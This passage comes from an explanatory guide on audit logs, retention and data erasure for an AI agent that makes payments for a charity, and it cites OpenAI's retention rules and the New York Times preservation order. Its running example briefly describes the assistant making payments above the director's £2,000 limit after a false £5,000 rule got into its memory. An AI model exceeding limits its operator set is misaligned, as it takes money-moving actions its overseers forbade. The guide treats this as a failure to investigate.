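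That weakens the log as evidence, because the charity could no longer use it to check a copy of the email that Northside later produced.

**Personal data can be stored outside the chain.** The bookkeeper appears in the log as "person 17", and a separate table links that number to her name and contact details. The charity can delete her details by removing one row from the table. This simple method suits names and addresses, but it doesn't necessarily make the log anonymous. If the log shows that person 17 sent Northside's invoices on day 20, anyone who knows that Northside has only one bookkeeper can identify her.

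**Destroying an encryption key.** The harness encrypts each message with a separate key, stores the encrypted text in the log, and keeps the keys elsewhere. When the charity destroys a key, the message becomes unreadable in every copy of the log, including backups that nobody can edit. The encrypted text doesn't change, so the chain needs no special treatment.

The method fails if a backup of the key store still holds the key, or if someone has already saved the readable text. If one key covers a whole saved context window, which may mention a dozen people, destroying that key erases the evidence about all of them. The charity should therefore store each message once, as suggested earlier to save space, and give each message its own key.

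A regulator may accept key destruction as erasure in some circumstances but not others, because encryption that is secure now might not stay secure. For the most sensitive details, the charity should also delete the encrypted text wherever it can.

### The bookkeeper's request

On day 60 the bookkeeper asks the charity in writing to delete everything it holds about her. By then the charity is seeking compensation from its software supplier over the payments, and her day 20 email is part of the evidence.

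The director shouldn't refuse the whole request because of the claim, and she shouldn't delete everything either. She has to decide item by item.

| What the charity holds | What it should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice NV-212, with the bookkeeper's name as contact | Keep for the accounting period | Charities in England and Wales must generally keep accounting records for six years |
| Her sentence about the £5,000 limit, with her name and the date | Move to a restricted store until the claim ends | Shows where the false rule came from |
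| Her mobile number and the remark about her operation | Delete now | Neither helps the claim |
| The assistant's file on Northside | Remove her details, and redact earlier versions | The assistant can work without them |
| Saved context windows | Delete the same details, and keep the rest that the claim needs | They contain copies of the file |
| The accountant's counts and hashes | Keep | They reveal nothing about her |

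The second and fourth rows treat the same email differently because the charity has two uses for it. The claim may justify keeping the sentence as evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving the bookkeeper's details where the assistant will read them every time Northside sends a bill. Data protection law also has a milder remedy than deletion, called restriction, which Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* covers. An organisation may keep storing restricted data but use it only for limited purposes, such as legal claims. If the bookkeeper disputes the charity's reasons for keeping the email, the charity may have to restrict it while it considers her objection.

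The charity should tell her what it deleted, what it kept, why, and when it will review that decision. It must also pass the request on to others who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The software supplier could be one of them.

If the record of the deletion said "deleted the bookkeeper's number and the note about her operation", it would put the information back. A safer entry would read "Request 4, day 63. The director removed two fields from each of 31 stored items." The charity should also keep the item numbers so that it can repeat the deletions if it ever restores a backup from day 50.

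### Deletion has to reach the copies

Deleting the note from the assistant's memory file would achieve little if the email stayed in the inbox. The next time the assistant summarised Northside's messages, it could write the note again.

ChatGPT's users face the same problem. To remove something from its memory, OpenAI advises deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the user first mentioned it. The user should then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Several controls that sound like deletion do less than a user might expect:

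- Turning memory off leaves past chats in place. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.
- Disconnecting an app stops future access but leaves the conversations that have already used its content.
- Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT remembered from it beforehand.

Changes also take time to spread through the system, so an organisation should delete the original first, then everything derived from it, and finally search for the deleted detail to make sure it has gone. If it deletes a summary while the original still exists, a background job may rebuild the summary.

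Search indexes need a separate deletion step. A vector index can still expose personal data after the original item is deleted, because it often stores the text beside the vectors. Even without the text, a search for "Northside operation" might return the deleted item's ID. The source links recommended earlier for memory items help here too, because software can follow them from the email to every item the assistant derived from it. Without those links, someone has to search for the bookkeeper's name, which would miss any summary that refers to her only as "the contact at Northside".

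### Thirty days against six weeks

An organisation that keeps no logs of its own may hope that the model's provider has them. In OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company sets out how long it normally keeps data:

| Product | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide, and deleted chats go within 30 days |
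| API (access for other companies' software) | Inputs and outputs leave OpenAI's logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

Any of these periods can be longer if the law requires it. API customers can also choose to have some content stored longer so that their applications work.

A 30-day limit on keeping logs is sensible for privacy but too short for the charity's investigation. If its assistant ran on an API with that limit and the director started looking into the payments on day 42, the earliest entries would already have been deleted.

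| Event | Log expires | Position on day 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the director sets the £2,000 limit | Day 31 | Gone for 11 days |
| Day 12: compaction drops the rule | Day 42 | Expires that day |
| Day 20: the assistant stores the £5,000 line | Day 50 | Eight days left |
| Day 39: the two payments | Day 69 | 27 days left |

The record of the director's instruction would have expired eight days before the assistant disobeyed it. The 30-day default for memory versions, described earlier, causes the same difficulty. A provider's log helps with problems people notice quickly, but an agent's mistake can begin weeks before its first visible effect.

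The charity should keep its own records and decide how long to keep each kind. It might keep payment entries for six years, approvals and rule changes for as long as the payments they affect, and full context windows for 90 days. If the director opens an investigation, she should immediately suspend deletion of the relevant records and let the rest be deleted on schedule. The 90-day period is a judgement, and it is long enough to cover two monthly bank statements and some delay in reading them.

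### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a judge in New York later ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* dates the order to 13 May 2025. The newspaper wanted the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles.

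The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most API customers. Users who had deleted a chat could no longer count on it disappearing within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, and OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users.

The two sides later agreed to end the preservation duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs for accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations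 had identified. OpenAI reported that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

A separate dispute concerned what the newspaper's lawyers could read. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives the company's side. The newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, and the court eventually ordered access to 20 million. OpenAI removed or masked personal details before complying, and used access controls meant to stop the lawyers from copying or printing irrelevant material.

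The case supports both sides of the argument about retention. The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began. By then, anything users had deleted in the first year would normally have been gone, and some of it may have been relevant. But the order also covered the conversations of millions of people who had no part in the dispute. An order made at the start and limited to accounts or topics connected with the claim would probably have preserved better evidence and exposed fewer people. An organisation can make narrow preservation possible by labelling its records so that it can find the ones relevant to a dispute.

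### Who may read the record

Few people need to read the whole log. The charity could set up three views of it.

| Reader | Normal view | What needs a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a volunteer | Their own requests, approvals and results | Anyone else's |
| Operator, here the director | Payments, refusals, rule changes and errors | The text of other people's conversations |
| Auditor, such as the accountant | Hashes, counts and the results of checks | Full entries and context windows for a named case |

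The software supplier's engineers would normally see only errors, timings and version numbers. If they needed the text of a conversation to fix a fault, the director could give them access for a day.

Some readers have legal rights of access. The bookkeeper can ask for a copy of her own data, but not anyone else's. Under the EU's amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through the body that supervises the market, which can request them from the provider or the deployer.

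The harness should also log each time someone opens restricted material. An entry might read "Day 44, 14:05. The accountant opened context C-3906 for case 1." It should leave out what the accountant read, or the log would become another copy of the restricted material. Someone other than the reader has to review these entries, so a trustee should check the ones that record the director's access.

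The most serious objection to keeping an audit trail of an agent is that it is also surveillance of the people who work with the agent. The approval record recommended earlier includes how long a prompt stayed open and how many others the person had answered that day, and a manager could easily use those figures to rank volunteers by speed. The law sometimes requires logs to identify staff. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the log to name whoever verified a match.

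Telling people about the logging is a minimum. Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But notice doesn't restrict what an employer later does with the data, and a volunteer who objects may have little choice but to leave. Data protection law generally bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Even so, a court can order access to records that a company kept for other reasons, as the OpenAI case shows.

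The objection is a good reason to record less about people than about the agent. The charity could delete the timing of approvals after 90 days unless a case is open, ban its use in appraisals, and give individual figures only to the auditor. Dropping all approval records would go too far, because staff may need them to defend themselves. If the director blamed a volunteer for approving a bad payment, the saved prompt might show that the software had never shown the volunteer the £2,000 limit.
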